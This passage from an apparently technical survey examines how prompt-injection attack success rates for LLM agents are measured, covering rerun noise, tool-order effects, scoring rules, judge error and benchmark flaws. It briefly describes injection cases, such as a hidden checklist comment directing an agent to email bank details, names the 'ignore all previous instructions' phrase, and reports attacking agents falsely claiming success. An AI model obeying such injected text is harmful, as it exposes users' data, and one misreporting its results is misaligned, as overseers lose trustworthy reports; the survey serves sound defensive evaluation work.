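| Qwen3-8B, travel, thinking | 44% | 0.35 | 32% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking, no thinking | 6% | 0.53 | 5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking, thinking | 51% | 0.30 | 35% |

The last column applies the formula to the published ASR and V. Its highest value, 35%, matches the largest disagreement Jia and colleagues report. A full rerun could be noisier, because an agent that starts from the beginning may take different steps before it reaches the injection.

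The extra noise comes from the reasoning itself. Switching Qwen3-8B to the thinking mode's sampling settings without turning thinking on left V almost unchanged. In the banking suite, Jia and colleagues also cut the model's reasoning short and let it continue several times from the cut. The first 30% of the reasoning resolved about a third of the uncertainty that remained when the model read the injection, and the first 70% resolved about three fifths. The noise also depended on the attack's wording. An injection that posed as a message from the user left many outcomes uncertain, while one that told the agent to ignore all previous instructions had a nearly fixed outcome in each case, even with thinking on.

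Models can give inconsistent results for the same case even without thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 23% of cases without thinking and 19% with it, so testers have to measure the noise for each agent.

The overall ASR is much steadier than the individual verdicts, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. That is steady enough to distinguish an agent with a 10% ASR from one with a 40% ASR, but not to measure small effects. Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's ASR in the travel suite by 4.6 points on average. A team that ran each mode once would have found an increase instead 14% of the time, and less than half the true effect 25% of the time. Getting a reliable verdict on each case, for example to train an attack detector, takes even more runs. For Qwen3-8B with thinking, a majority vote needed 3 to 11 runs per case on three of the suites to match the more likely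 outcome 90% of the time, and for Nemotron it needed 17.

Few security papers include enough repeated runs to detect these effects. Bounite and Iklassov cite *Attack Success Rate Is Not a Number* (Pathade, Pawar and Patil, 2026) as finding that most papers report neither repeated runs nor variance, and that single runs rank defences wrongly. *Ajar* (2026), which scores how much privilege a defence leaves open, gives an example of this misranking. The defences kept their original order when scores were averaged over repeated runs, but neighbouring defences swapped places in single runs.

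### A test with very little noise

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, found far less noise in a test of function calling, which means turning a request into a correct tool call. They ran three commercially hosted models ten times each on 150 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, at temperature 0. Results varied between runs on only one task for one model, three for another and four for the third.

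They then reworded the requests without changing their meaning, for example by removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. Average accuracy barely moved, but the set of tasks the models got right changed. The paper reports that rewording produced a spread 11 to 58 times as large as rerunning did, but the two spreads measure different things. The rewording figure is the spread of differences on single tasks, while the rerun figure is the spread of differences in the whole score, where changes on 150 tasks average out. The appendix also gives the rerun spread for single tasks. Squaring a single-task spread gives roughly the share of results that differ.

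| Model | Results that differ between two identical runs | Results that differ between two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

On this comparison, changing the wording affects results much more than rerunning does for the smallest model, about three times as much for Gemini, and no more for Llama-3.3-70B. The audit's advice to use computing power for rewordings instead of reruns therefore has less support than the headline ratio suggests.

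The low rerun noise may not carry over to security tests. Each task was a single exchange, and Gemini wrote an average of 189 thinking tokens per call, while Qwen3-8B typically wrote more than a thousand at the step where it read the injection. Chen and colleagues warn against applying their result to agents that work over many steps. Rerun noise was intermediate in *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents with four runs per combination of task and harness. Its ASR was 46.0% for one run and 51.0% when an attack counted as successful if it worked in either of two runs. The additional five points come from cases where the attack failed in the first run and succeeded in the second. The reverse is equally likely, so two runs disagreed about 10% of the time.

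### Putting an interval on an ASR

If a test has N independent cases and one run of each, the standard error of the ASR is:

√[ASR × (1 − ASR) / N]

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. For an observed ASR of 20% on 400 cases, it runs from 16% to 24%. This formula is unreliable near zero, and at an observed ASR of 0% it gives an interval with no width. An agent that resists all 40 attacks in a test could still have a true ASR of about 7%.

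Such an interval allows for the possibility that the team might have picked other cases of the same kind. The spread between repeat runs answers a narrower question, namely how much the score would change if the team ran the same cases again. *V³AST-Bench* rightly warns that its standard deviations across four runs are not confidence intervals. Using V, the two sources of uncertainty can go into one formula, where K is the number of runs per case:

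variance of the ASR = ASR × (1 − ASR) × [V / N + (1 − V) / (N × K)]

More runs per case shrink only the second term. For Qwen3-8B with thinking on all four AgentDojo suites, the ASR is 32%, V is 0.62 and N is 518, so the standard error is 2.0 points with one run per case. Four runs per case lower it to 1.7, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 1.6. Doubling the number of cases and running each once would lower it to 1.4. Repeats help most when V is low, or when two systems are compared on the same cases and the effect of the choice of cases largely cancels out.

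Attacks that share a scenario are not independent, because if an agent has a weak spot in that scenario, many of them succeed together. Margins of error that assume independence are therefore too narrow. In Anthropic's first coding test of Claude Fable 5.1, 9.26% of 8,000 attempts succeeded. Treating the attempts as independent gives an interval of 0.6 percentage points either way. But the attempts came from only 40 scenarios, and no attack succeeded in nine of them. Even if the other 31 were all equally weak, an interval that accounts for the shared scenarios would be 1.6 points either way, and any variation among those 31 would widen it.

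The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws 40 scenarios at random from the original 40, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the attempts from each. The analyst then calculates the ASR of this sample, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

The analyst still has to decide what counts as a cluster. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), which rewrites parts of existing tests, groups runs by the unit it rewrote, which is the tool in ASB and the base case in AgentDojo. *MemForm* (2026), a test of attacks on agents' memory, builds several questions from each family of related material and resamples whole cases instead of single questions. AgentDojo cases are harder to group because two of them can share a user task, an attacker goal or neither. An analyst who wants to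 generalise to new kinds of attack also has only 27 attacker goals to work from.

When intervals account for clustering, most of a claimed result can turn out to be indistinguishable from zero. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a defence that lowered the ASR from 4.3% to 0.5% in AgentDojo's banking suite. In the other three suites, the interval for the improvement included zero, so reporting only the banking result would have been misleading even though it was accurate.

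A significance test can't establish that two methods differ if each was run only once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a small p-value can correctly describe those two runs, but it doesn't measure how much each method's results vary from run to run.

### A hash seed that changes the verdict

Repeat runs don't measure the effect of a setting that stays the same in every run. Bounite and Iklassov looked for settings, which they call "content-free state", that can change a verdict even though they have nothing to do with the agent, the attack or the defence.

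In one ASB case, the agent plays a psychological counsellor with two ordinary tools, and the attacker adds a third called DiagnosisManipulation. With Llama-3.1-8B as the model, the attack failed in one run and succeeded in another. Both runs used the same task, tools, injected instruction, model and server, and differed only in the hash seed of Python, the language ASB is written in.

ASB puts the names of the agent's tools and the attacker's tool into a Python set, which has no defined order, and then turns the set back into a list. The list's order depends on hashes of the names, which Python computes using a seed that changes by default each time it starts. ASB does not fix this seed, so the attacker's tool can appear in a different place on the list given to the model after each new start.

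Bounite and Iklassov ran 400 ASB cases on seven open models with three to six seeds each. Two runs with the same seed on the same server agreed on every case. Pairs of Llama-3.1-8B runs with different seeds disagreed on 14.2% of cases on average and 17.0% at most. For the other six models, the averages ranged from 2.3% to 9.5%.

Most of these changes did not show up in the ASR, because cases that flipped one way offset cases that flipped the other way. Llama-3.1-8B's ASR varied by no more than 5.0 points across five seeds. Gemma-3-27B had an ASR of 8.2% with each of two seeds, although 7.0% of its verdicts differed between them, so about 14 of the 33 attacks that succeeded with one seed failed with the other, and about 14 others succeeded.

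To confirm that tool order caused the changes in verdict, Bounite and Iklassov compared 20,770 pairs of runs of the same case with different seeds. The verdict changed in 1,313 pairs, but in none of the 5,439 pairs where both seeds happened to put the tools in the same order. InjecAgent lists its tools in a fixed order, and changing the seed changed none of its 397 verdicts.

### Sorting the tool list

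Sorting the tools alphabetically gives every run the same order and makes the results repeatable, but it can change the ASR much more than the seed did.

| Model | Sorted | Reverse-sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.0% | 8.2% |
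| Qwen3-8B | 9.0% | 11.0% |

The attacker tools in ASB have names that start with a capital letter, such as DiagnosisManipulation, while the ordinary tools have lower-case names. Standard computer sorting puts capitals before lower-case letters, so sorting the tool list always puts the attacker's tool first, and reverse-sorting always puts it last. Some models favour the first tool on a list. For Llama-3.1-8B, 84 attacks succeeded only with the sorted list and 9 only with the reversed one, so the changes were mostly in the same direction and did not cancel out.

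Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B look equally vulnerable when the list is reverse-sorted, but they are more than 12 points apart when it is sorted. Two other pairs swap ranks: Llama-3.1-70B with Qwen3.5-9B, and Gemma-3-27B with Qwen3-8B. A programmer who adds one line of code to sort a list is unlikely to expect it to affect which model looks safer.

The position of the whole tool list also affects the attack success rate. Jia and colleagues moved Qwen3-8B's tool descriptions from their usual place in the system prompt to after the latest tool result. By AgentDojo's own scoring, the attack success rate fell from 34% to 19% in the banking suite and from 60% to 35% in the Slack suite.

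### Why a fixed seed is not enough

Fixing the hash seed makes an ASB result reproducible, because anyone who uses the same seed on the same server gets the same 400 verdicts. It also makes the result look more certain than it is, because ten repeats with one seed have a standard deviation of zero even if another seed would change the verdicts. Two teams using different seeds could publish different scores for the same model, and both scores would be reproducible.

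Researchers who fix the seed can still choose the one that gives the best result. ASB's sandwich defence, which repeats the user's task, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another. Someone selling the defence could report only the 4.5-point drop, with full instructions for reproducing it. Many published effects are small enough for this to matter. The original ASB paper reports 39 effects of these prompt defences on 13 models, each from a single value. Bounite and Iklassov count 32 that are no larger than 5.0 points, the amount by which changing the seed alone moved Llama-3.1-8B's ASR. The models were different, so this doesn't prove that those 32 effects are noise.

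The order of the tools sometimes matters. If the attacker can choose where a malicious tool appears, the right attack success rate (ASR) to report is the one with that tool in the worst position, which is 48.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. If a product always lists its tools in one order, its customers need the ASR for that order. For a general claim about a model and a set of tools, neither order is more relevant than any other, so an average over random orders is more appropriate.

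### The margin test

Bounite and Iklassov propose a strict test of whether such settings could explain a difference between two systems. Changing one of N verdicts moves an ASR by 1/N. If a new seed changes a share m_A of system A's verdicts and m_B of system B's, the difference between their ASRs can move by at most m_A + m_B, and it moves that far only if every change shifts the difference in the same direction.

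The tester runs both systems with the same two seeds and calculates the share of each system's verdicts that change between seeds. The sum of the two shares is the margin. The tester attributes a difference between the systems' results to the systems themselves only if it is larger than the margin with both seeds.

For the sandwich defence on Llama-3.1-8B, changing the seed altered 59 of the 400 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it. The margin is (59 + 44) / 400, or 25.8 points. The defence fails the test because its measured reductions of 4.5 and 1.8 points are far below this margin. The warning placed around the user's task on Mistral-Nemo-12B passes, with reductions of more than 25 points against a margin of 6.2.

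Most of the defence effects in the previous section failed this strict test, which rejects even some effects that are very probably real. On Qwen3-32B, for example, the sandwich defence lowered the ASR by 18.5 and 16.0 points, while the undefended model's ASR varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds. Both reductions still fail the test, because changing the seed changed about 10% of the model's verdicts, with and without the defence, which gives a margin of 21.0 points.

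Changes caused by a random seed mostly cancel, but 84 of the 93 verdicts that sorting changed on Llama-3.1-8B went the same way. The margin test, which assumes the worst, is therefore useful for results whose settings somebody may have selected or whose fixed rule may favour one side. It is poorly suited to measuring a modest improvement, and a defence that fails it may still have an effect.

The guarantee covers only settings that change no more verdicts than switching between the two tested seeds did. Across all the seeds tried, the number of cases whose verdict changed at least once was 1.5 to 2.3 times the number that changed between two seeds.

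### Random orders with a key

It is better to randomise the tool order deliberately. The evaluator draws a long random number as a key and combines it with the identity of each case and tool to calculate a scrambled value. Sorting the tools by that value shuffles them separately for each case. Anyone with the key can reproduce the shuffle exactly, and neither the hash seed nor the tools' naming style affects it.

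After Bounite and Iklassov added keyed orders to ASB, changing the seed altered no verdicts for any of the seven models. Before, it had altered between 7 and 59 of each model's 400 verdicts. Switching between two keys still changed the verdict on 13.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's cases, but an evaluator can average the results over many keys. Over twelve keys, the model's ASR was 38.1%, between the 29.5% and 48.2% measured with the two sorted lists.

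The disagreement between two keys also predicts how many keys an average needs. If two runs disagree on a share d of N cases and the cases vary independently, the standard deviation of an average over K keys is:

√[d / (2 × N × K)]

With d = 13.6% and N = 400, the formula gives 1.3 points for one key and about 0.5 for eight. Shuffling each case separately helps make the independence assumption realistic. A single hash seed reorders every list at once, and across the seven models it made the ASR's variance 1.7 times what the formula predicts.

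Two tests use these averages to detect effects that the margin test is too strict to accept. In the randomization test, the evaluator runs the defended agent with six keys and the undefended agent with six others. If the defence does nothing, the labels "defended" and "undefended" are arbitrary. There are 924 ways to assign them to the twelve runs, six of each, and the p-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. To check the test's power, Bounite and Iklassov created an artificial effect of exactly three points by making randomly chosen attacks fail in one group of Llama-3.1-8B runs. The randomization test detected the effect in all 2,000 trials, while a standard test on one run per side detected it in 29.5%.

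Using different keys for the defended and undefended runs can still distort the size of an effect. With separate sets of six keys, the sandwich defence appeared to lower Llama-3.1-8B's ASR by 3.2 points. But even without a defence, ASR was 1.6 points higher on the keys used for the defended runs, so the defence lowered ASR by 4.8 points on those keys.

Matched keys solve this problem because the runs with and without the defence use the same keys, so each case has the same tool order in both. Each key then produces one difference in ASR. If the defence has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The matched test therefore flips the signs in every possible way and counts how often the total is at least as large as the observed one. Eight keys give 256 combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or 0.008.

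Bounite and Iklassov wrote down the design of a final matched test before running it with eight new keys. The sandwich defence lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR with every key, by between 3.5 and 6.0 points. The average reduction was 4.8 points (p = 0.016 after correcting for the two models tested). The defence's effect, which had failed the margin test by a wide gap, is therefore real on this model. On Qwen3.5-9B, ASR rose by an average of 0.3 points, which the test could not distinguish from zero.

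This precision requires sixteen runs instead of two. On the paper's hardware, a comparison with eight keys per side takes 8 to 38 hours of GPU time, depending on the model. That is practical for an open model of this size, but much less so for a frontier model that reasons at length.

### Commercial models

The detailed evidence on hash seeds comes from one suite, ASB, and from open models with at most 70 billion parameters. AgentDojo is much less sensitive to the seed, where it affects the order of the simulated participants and changes the agent's input in only 35 of 726 cases. Llama-3.1-8B's outcome changed in six of those cases.

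Bounite and Iklassov could not tell whether changing the seed affects verdicts for commercial models, because server noise already changes them between identical runs. Identical ASB reruns through Google's API changed 13.8% of the verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. The seed's effect could be as large as it is for open models, or there could be none.

A fixed rule such as sorting would be easier to detect. By the formula for averages, 13.8% disagreement on 400 cases adds only about 1.3 points of noise to the ASR of a single run, so a shift like the 18.7 points between Llama-3.1-8B's two sorted lists would stand out. The published comparison of sorted and reverse-sorted lists covers only the seven open models, so a tester using a commercial model would have to run it with both orders to measure the effect on ASR.

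## What counts as a successful attack

Whether a run counts as a successful attack can depend on the scoring rule. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) applied two rules to the same logs of 258 attack runs. The attack success rate (ASR) was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's target tool counted as success, and 1.2% when scoring also took into account what the agent used the tool for.

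### Tool names and arguments

A tool call has a name and arguments, such as the text of a database query or the address on an email. In Shaw's example, a user asks an agent to open a checklist for new vendors and confirm that each vendor exists in the database. An attacker has hidden a comment in the checklist with instructions for the agent to look up the vendors' bank accounts and email them to an outside address.

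An agent that ignores the comment still has to query the database, because the user asked it to. If the database tool is on the attacker's list of target tools, a scorer that checks only tool names will record a successful attack, even though the agent resisted the injection.

Shaw's corrected scorer counts an attack as successful only if a single call has both the right tool and the right arguments. In this example, that is an email to an address containing "vendor-check". The change corrected 53 verdicts, leaving three successful attacks out of 258, or 1.2%. With so few successes, another set of attacks could easily have given double or half that rate.

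Scoring by name works when no legitimate task needs the attacker's tool, as in Agent Security Bench (ASB). Scoring by arguments can also give wrong results, because it can miss a partly completed attack. Under the rule in the example, an agent that looked up the bank accounts but never sent the email would count as secure, even though it had carried out half the attacker's instruction.

### Attacks that never reach the agent

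In the harness that Shaw audited, 39 of the 43 attack texts never reached the agent. The code planted a text only if a written description of its location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it planted nothing and gave no error, and the run still counted as an attack.

When the scorer checks only tool names, an ordinary database query can count as a successful attack even if the intended attack text is missing. Missing attack text would normally make an agent look secure, since the agent has nothing to obey. Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 62.8% in the old harness. In Shaw's corrected harness, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed its instructions.

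The drop from 62.8% to zero is weaker evidence than the rescored logs because the corrected harness also delivered different attacks. Shaw warns that cruder or adaptive attacks might still succeed, and attacks on the same model often succeeded in Bounite and Iklassov's ASB tests.

Even a correctly planted attack has no effect if the agent finishes before reading it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* reports that the ASR for GPT-4o-mini fell from 60% when the injection was in the first tool result to 0% when it was in the fifth. Because the ASR doesn't distinguish resisting an injection from never reading it, the paper separately counts runs in which the agent stopped before reaching the injection.

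*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) shows how much the definition of a successful attack can matter. In one of the paper's attacks, an agent runs into an error while shopping and searches a forum for a fix. A planted post tells it to save its login session data to a file and upload it to the attacker's site. The study counts an upload of the exact data as a full compromise and an upload of any other file as a partial leak. The counts below are the ones that match the published percentages for GPT-5.2.

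| Rule | Runs | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Full compromise, out of all runs | 44 of 72 | 61% |
| Full compromise or partial leak, out of all runs | 46 of 72 | 64% |
| Full compromise, out of runs that reached the attack | 44 of 57 | 77% |

Leaving out every run in which the agent did not reach the attack can also hide a real defence. In another of the study's attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never reached the malicious page that completes the attack, and it warned the user about the scheme in 92% of runs. Malla and Siby count avoidance with a warning as a successful defence, and they label a run inconclusive only if the agent did not reach the attack and gave no warning.

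### Broken runs and the denominator

Some runs fail before the agent can do anything. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's ASB runs, the model server rejected all 400 requests because the models' templates did not accept ASB's message format. ASB can only score an attack as a success or a failure, so it recorded 400 failed attacks in each run and reported an ASR of 0%.

Bounite and Iklassov add a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases that end in a server error, a rejected request, a crash or a cut-off before any action. If s attacks succeed in N runs, of which u are inconclusive, there are two ways to calculate the rate:

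ASR over all runs = s / N

ASR over conclusive runs = s / (N − u)

Suppose 30 of 100 attacks succeed against an agent without a safeguard, and no runs crash. With the safeguard, 24 attacks succeed, 56 fail and 20 runs crash. Over all runs, the ASR falls from 30% to 24%. Over the 80 conclusive runs, it stays at 30% (24 of 80), so the safeguard appears to have done nothing except cause crashes. If the crashed runs had finished, the ASR could have been anywhere from 24% to 44%.

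Something similar happened with Mistral-Nemo-12B and the ASB defence that puts markers around the user's task. The server rejected up to 71 of the 400 cases with the defence and 4 without it. ASB reported an ASR of 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without it, but on the 320 cases that reached the model in every run of the comparison, the defence raised the ASR from 30.3% to 35.6%.

Excluding broken runs can also skew the results. If long or unusual tasks crash more often, the remaining cases no longer represent the whole test. Bounite and Iklassov compared both systems on the same remaining cases, which keeps the comparison fair but still leaves out the excluded cases.

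### Agents that stop acting

An agent that runs normally but never calls a tool is different from one that crashes. The test worked and the attack failed, so Bounite and Iklassov keep the run's score of 0. But a defence can lower the attack success rate (ASR) by making the agent stop doing its task.

On Mistral-Nemo-12B, a warning around the user's task stopped 110 attacks that had succeeded without it. In 76 of those cases (69%), the agent called no tools and replied with written plans. Four defence effects in the study lowered the ASR by enough to pass its strict margin test. Across those four, inaction accounted for 35% to 69% of the attacks stopped.

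An attack in ASB can't succeed unless the agent calls a tool, so the ASR splits into two parts:

ASR = share of cases in which the agent acts × ASR among those cases

| Agent and defence | Agent acts | ASR when it acts | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, no defence | 94.6% | 32.8% | 31.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, warning | 40.8% | 11.9% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no defence | 80.8% | 24.5% | 19.8% |
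| Qwen3.5-9B, markers | 44.2% | 26.0% | 11.5% |

The warning made Mistral-Nemo-12B act less often, and attacks also succeeded less often when it did act. The markers did not make Qwen3.5-9B more resistant when it acted, so its whole improvement came from acting less often. This split between acting less and resisting more is only a rough guide, because the agent may act in different cases with and without the defence.

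### Separating resistance from incapacity

Some agents fail to carry out attacks because they can't use tools. Shaw screened each model on ten trivial tool tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten by writing ordinary text instead of valid tool calls, so Shaw calls its security "unmeasurable". Gemma 4 12B, which an earlier evaluation had described as unable to use tools, completed all ten. Shaw attributes its earlier failures to a test environment that lacked the files and emails the tasks required.

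The harmless twin tasks that Wu and colleagues built for web agents check ability case by case. If an attack tries to make the agent download a suspicious file, the twin simply asks it to click the download button. A failed attack is a defence success if the agent completes the twin. Otherwise it is a capability failure and drops out of the calculation:

ASR = attack successes / (attack successes + defence successes)

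Correcting for capability can change the results considerably. Agent-E, which had the lowest ASR of the six open-source frameworks in the study, scored 20.24% by this formula. It could do only 61.33% of the tasks, so its ASR over all tasks would have been about 12.4%. Skyvern 2.0 could do 85.25% of the tasks, so its ASR would have fallen less, from 41.99% to about 35.8%. Ignoring capability would have made Agent-E look almost three times as secure as Skyvern 2.0, instead of about twice.

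The twin tasks can introduce errors too. If an agent resists an attack but fails the twin by chance, the resisted attack drops out of the denominator. Successful attacks always count, so chance failures on the twins can only raise the ASR.

Scoring with twins is also stricter about inaction than Bounite and Iklassov's approach. If a safeguard stops an agent from doing anything, the agent also fails the twins and gets no credit for the attacks that failed against it. This rule is better for judging whether a useful agent can resist attacks. But an organisation that wants to know how many attacks will cause damage should count every failed attack, whatever made it fail.

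### The arithmetic of an imperfect judge

Code can check whether money moved or a button was clicked, but deciding whether a forum post is biased usually takes a person or a judge (a language model that scores the run). A judge misses some real successes and reports some failed attacks as successful.

Let p be the true ASR. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly reports as successes. Real successes make up a share p of the runs and contribute TPR × p to the measured rate. Failed attacks make up the other 1 − p and contribute FPR × (1 − p). Adding the two gives:

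measured ASR = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

If the true ASR is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the measured ASR is 0.9% + 4.95%, or 5.85%. That is almost six times the true rate, and about 85% of the reported successes are false. With the same judge and a true ASR of 60%, the measured ASR would be 56%. A judge with these error rates overstates any true ASR below one third and understates any above it.

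If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true ASR:

p = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Small mistakes in the error rates greatly change the estimate of the true ASR when attacks rarely succeed. If the FPR in the example were 4% instead of 5%, a measured 5.85% would mean a true ASR of about 2.2% instead of 1%.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. In the example, this gives 5.85% × 15.4%, or 0.9%. This removes the false positives but doesn't account for missed successes, so a full correction also divides by the TPR, which brings the answer back to 1%. The second step matters in practice because the paper found that a dedicated classifier reported too many successes, while language model judges mostly missed real ones.

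Even the simple correction can change a ranking. In one comparison of jailbreak methods in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported attack success rate (ASR) had the lowest once the researchers adjusted for precision. That attack generates many variations, and the usual rule counts it as successful if the judge flags any one of them. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

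### The same judge on different agents

If a judge had the same error rates for every agent, its scores would be wrong but would usually rank the agents correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the error rates differ. Attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but its labels give attack success rates of 46% and 60%. These figures imply a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a comparison is fair.

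*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found large differences of this kind among coding agents. Its judges decided whether an agent had solved a programming task, and the researchers compared their verdicts with test results. The average FPR ranged from 37% to 61% across judges and rose with the agent's ability. The study covers programming tasks rather than attacks, but a security judge could have the same problem if failed runs by capable agents look more like successes.

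*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends calibrating the judge on the kind of agent it will score, checking a random sample of its verdicts, and reporting a range of possible values for agents the calibration doesn't cover. The procedure has not yet been tested on real agent evaluations with live judges.

Some judges are very accurate at narrow tasks. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to score text that agents wrote in response to harmful user requests. On a random sample of 672 outputs, its scores matched the consensus of two human annotators 99.55% of the time. That result supports using GPT-4o for those tasks, but not for scoring long runs in which the attacker's success depends on many actions.

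### Evidence order and self-grading

A judge's verdict can also depend on the order of its evidence. Bounite and Iklassov tested this with judges that approve or block a tool call before an agent carries it out. They gave seven judges 98 proposed calls, each with the relevant policy and conversation, and varied only the order of these parts.

Six of the judges changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the proposals when the order changed. When they were shown the same order again, they changed at most 4 of 97 decisions. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most stable, changing its decision on 7 of the 98 proposals. It saw fewer orders than the other judges, but they still changed 13% to 85% of their decisions when compared on only the orders it saw.

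Requiring judges to give the same answer in three random orders cut the share of contradictory decisions between two evaluations from 3–47% to 0–2%, but left 5–65% of proposals undecided. The proposals had no agreed correct answers, so the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy. It also didn't test judges that score completed attacks, though a scorer that reads a policy, a conversation and a list of actions could have the same weakness.

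Letting an agent grade its own attack is even less reliable. In the Lasso Security experiment, the attacking agents claimed 303 successes. According to TechTalks, 155 of those claims, more than half, were false, and the agents missed 30 real successes. They therefore recognised 148 of the 178 real successes, a true positive rate of 83%.

Lasso says self-grading would have given a success rate of about 42% when the true rate was 25%. By the formula for judge error, the agents claimed success in about 28% of their failed attacks (0.83 × 25% + 0.28 × 75% ≈ 42%). Lasso recommends either a separate judge that isn't told which framework it is scoring, or planting a secret and checking whether the exact text appears in the output. An exact match almost never gives a false positive, but it misses a secret that the agent has translated or encoded.

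### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat each attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying quantity, which depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker has and what the attacker can do. They consider a comparison of two ASRs meaningful if comparing the underlying quantities makes sense for the claim at hand (conceptual coherence) and each test measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity). Confidence intervals can't fix a failure of either condition, because they describe random variation, not systematic error.

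One published jailbreak study reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the study's method chose the best of 392 responses to each request, while the rival had only one response per request. Both percentages may be accurate, but comparing them doesn't establish that the new method is better.

They also tested how much repetition could achieve without any attack method. They sent 160 unmodified requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one successful response to 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had an ASR of 88% on the same model, with about as many tries. The studies used different judges, so the comparison is inexact, but the jailbreak method may have added little beyond repetition.

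A measurement of attack success can be invalid before any output is judged, because the requests themselves may not be harmful. The 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and concluded that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them. They considered seven borderline and two clearly harmless. A high ASR on those requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

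By this standard, AgentDojo and ASB scores are not comparable even if both scorers work perfectly, because the two suites define success differently. The argument doesn't apply to red-teaming that only tests whether a vulnerability exists, since one working attack is enough to show that it does.

### Flaws in the standard test suites

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, examined the success criteria of AgentDojo, ASB and InjecAgent while testing their own defence. Their largest correction was to ASB, where the agent plans a task and selects tools for each step, but the suite then adds the attacker's tool whether or not the agent chose it. When the researchers let GPT-4o choose freely from a list that still included the attacker's tools, its attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%.

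They argue that the original design overrides the agent's decisions and so doesn't measure prompt injection, which should work through the content that the agent reads. That is a strong objection to using 73.58% as a general measure of vulnerability. But an attacker's tool could also reach an agent's tool list in other ways, such as when a user installs a malicious extension, and the original design is closer to that situation. Bounite and Iklassov's ASB results also come from the original design, so they apply to agents that always have the attacker's tool available.

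With Bhagwatkar and colleagues' defence, a filter that removes suspicious instructions from tool results, the ASR was 0% on AgentDojo but 16.33% on ASB. They attribute the successful attacks on ASB to attacker tools that looked harmless, so the filter did not block them, but ASB still counted them as successes.

ASB's measure of legitimate work has the opposite weakness, because it checks only whether the agent called the expected tools. An agent based on Llama 70B called every available tool at each step and got a perfect score. The suite doesn't check whether the calls were in a sensible order, such as looking up a bank balance before making a transfer.

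In AgentDojo, the errors mostly affect utility. Some injections overwrite information that the user's task needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent can't complete the task even if it ignores the attack. One check requires a recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent fails if it sends the right message and then another. Correcting such cases raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%. A defence tested on the original version could look more damaging to ordinary work than it is.

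InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, so a defence that prevents the agent from working can score as well as a good one. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend against using InjecAgent or ASB scores in future security evaluations and propose a revised AgentDojo with stronger attacks.

### Partial success and severity

A yes-or-no verdict also hides how far an attack got and what stopped it. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, replaces it with four outcomes:

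| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | The model refused the malicious instruction or did only the harmless part of the task |
| B | The model carried out part of the attack and then stopped by itself |
| C | The model carried out the attack, but a protection in the agent framework blocked it |
| D | The attacker achieved the goal |

The usual ASR is the share of runs that end in D. Two agents could both have an ASR of 10%, even if the remaining 90% of runs end in A for the first agent and in C for the second. The second agent relies entirely on its framework to stop those attacks, so its ASR could rise to 100% if a developer moved its model to a framework without that protection.

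Han's outcomes show which layer stopped an attack, but not how serious a successful attack was. Sending a harmless email to a stranger and emptying a bank account would both count as D. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) instead grades severity by the action the agent took. A severity scale requires a judgement about which actions are worse, and that judgement can differ between a hospital and an online shop.

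An agent can also cause harm that doesn't show in the final state. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that an agent can return a correct and harmless answer after opening files it had no permission to read or passing private information to the wrong agent. A scorer that checks only the answer, or only whether the environment changed, would miss both.

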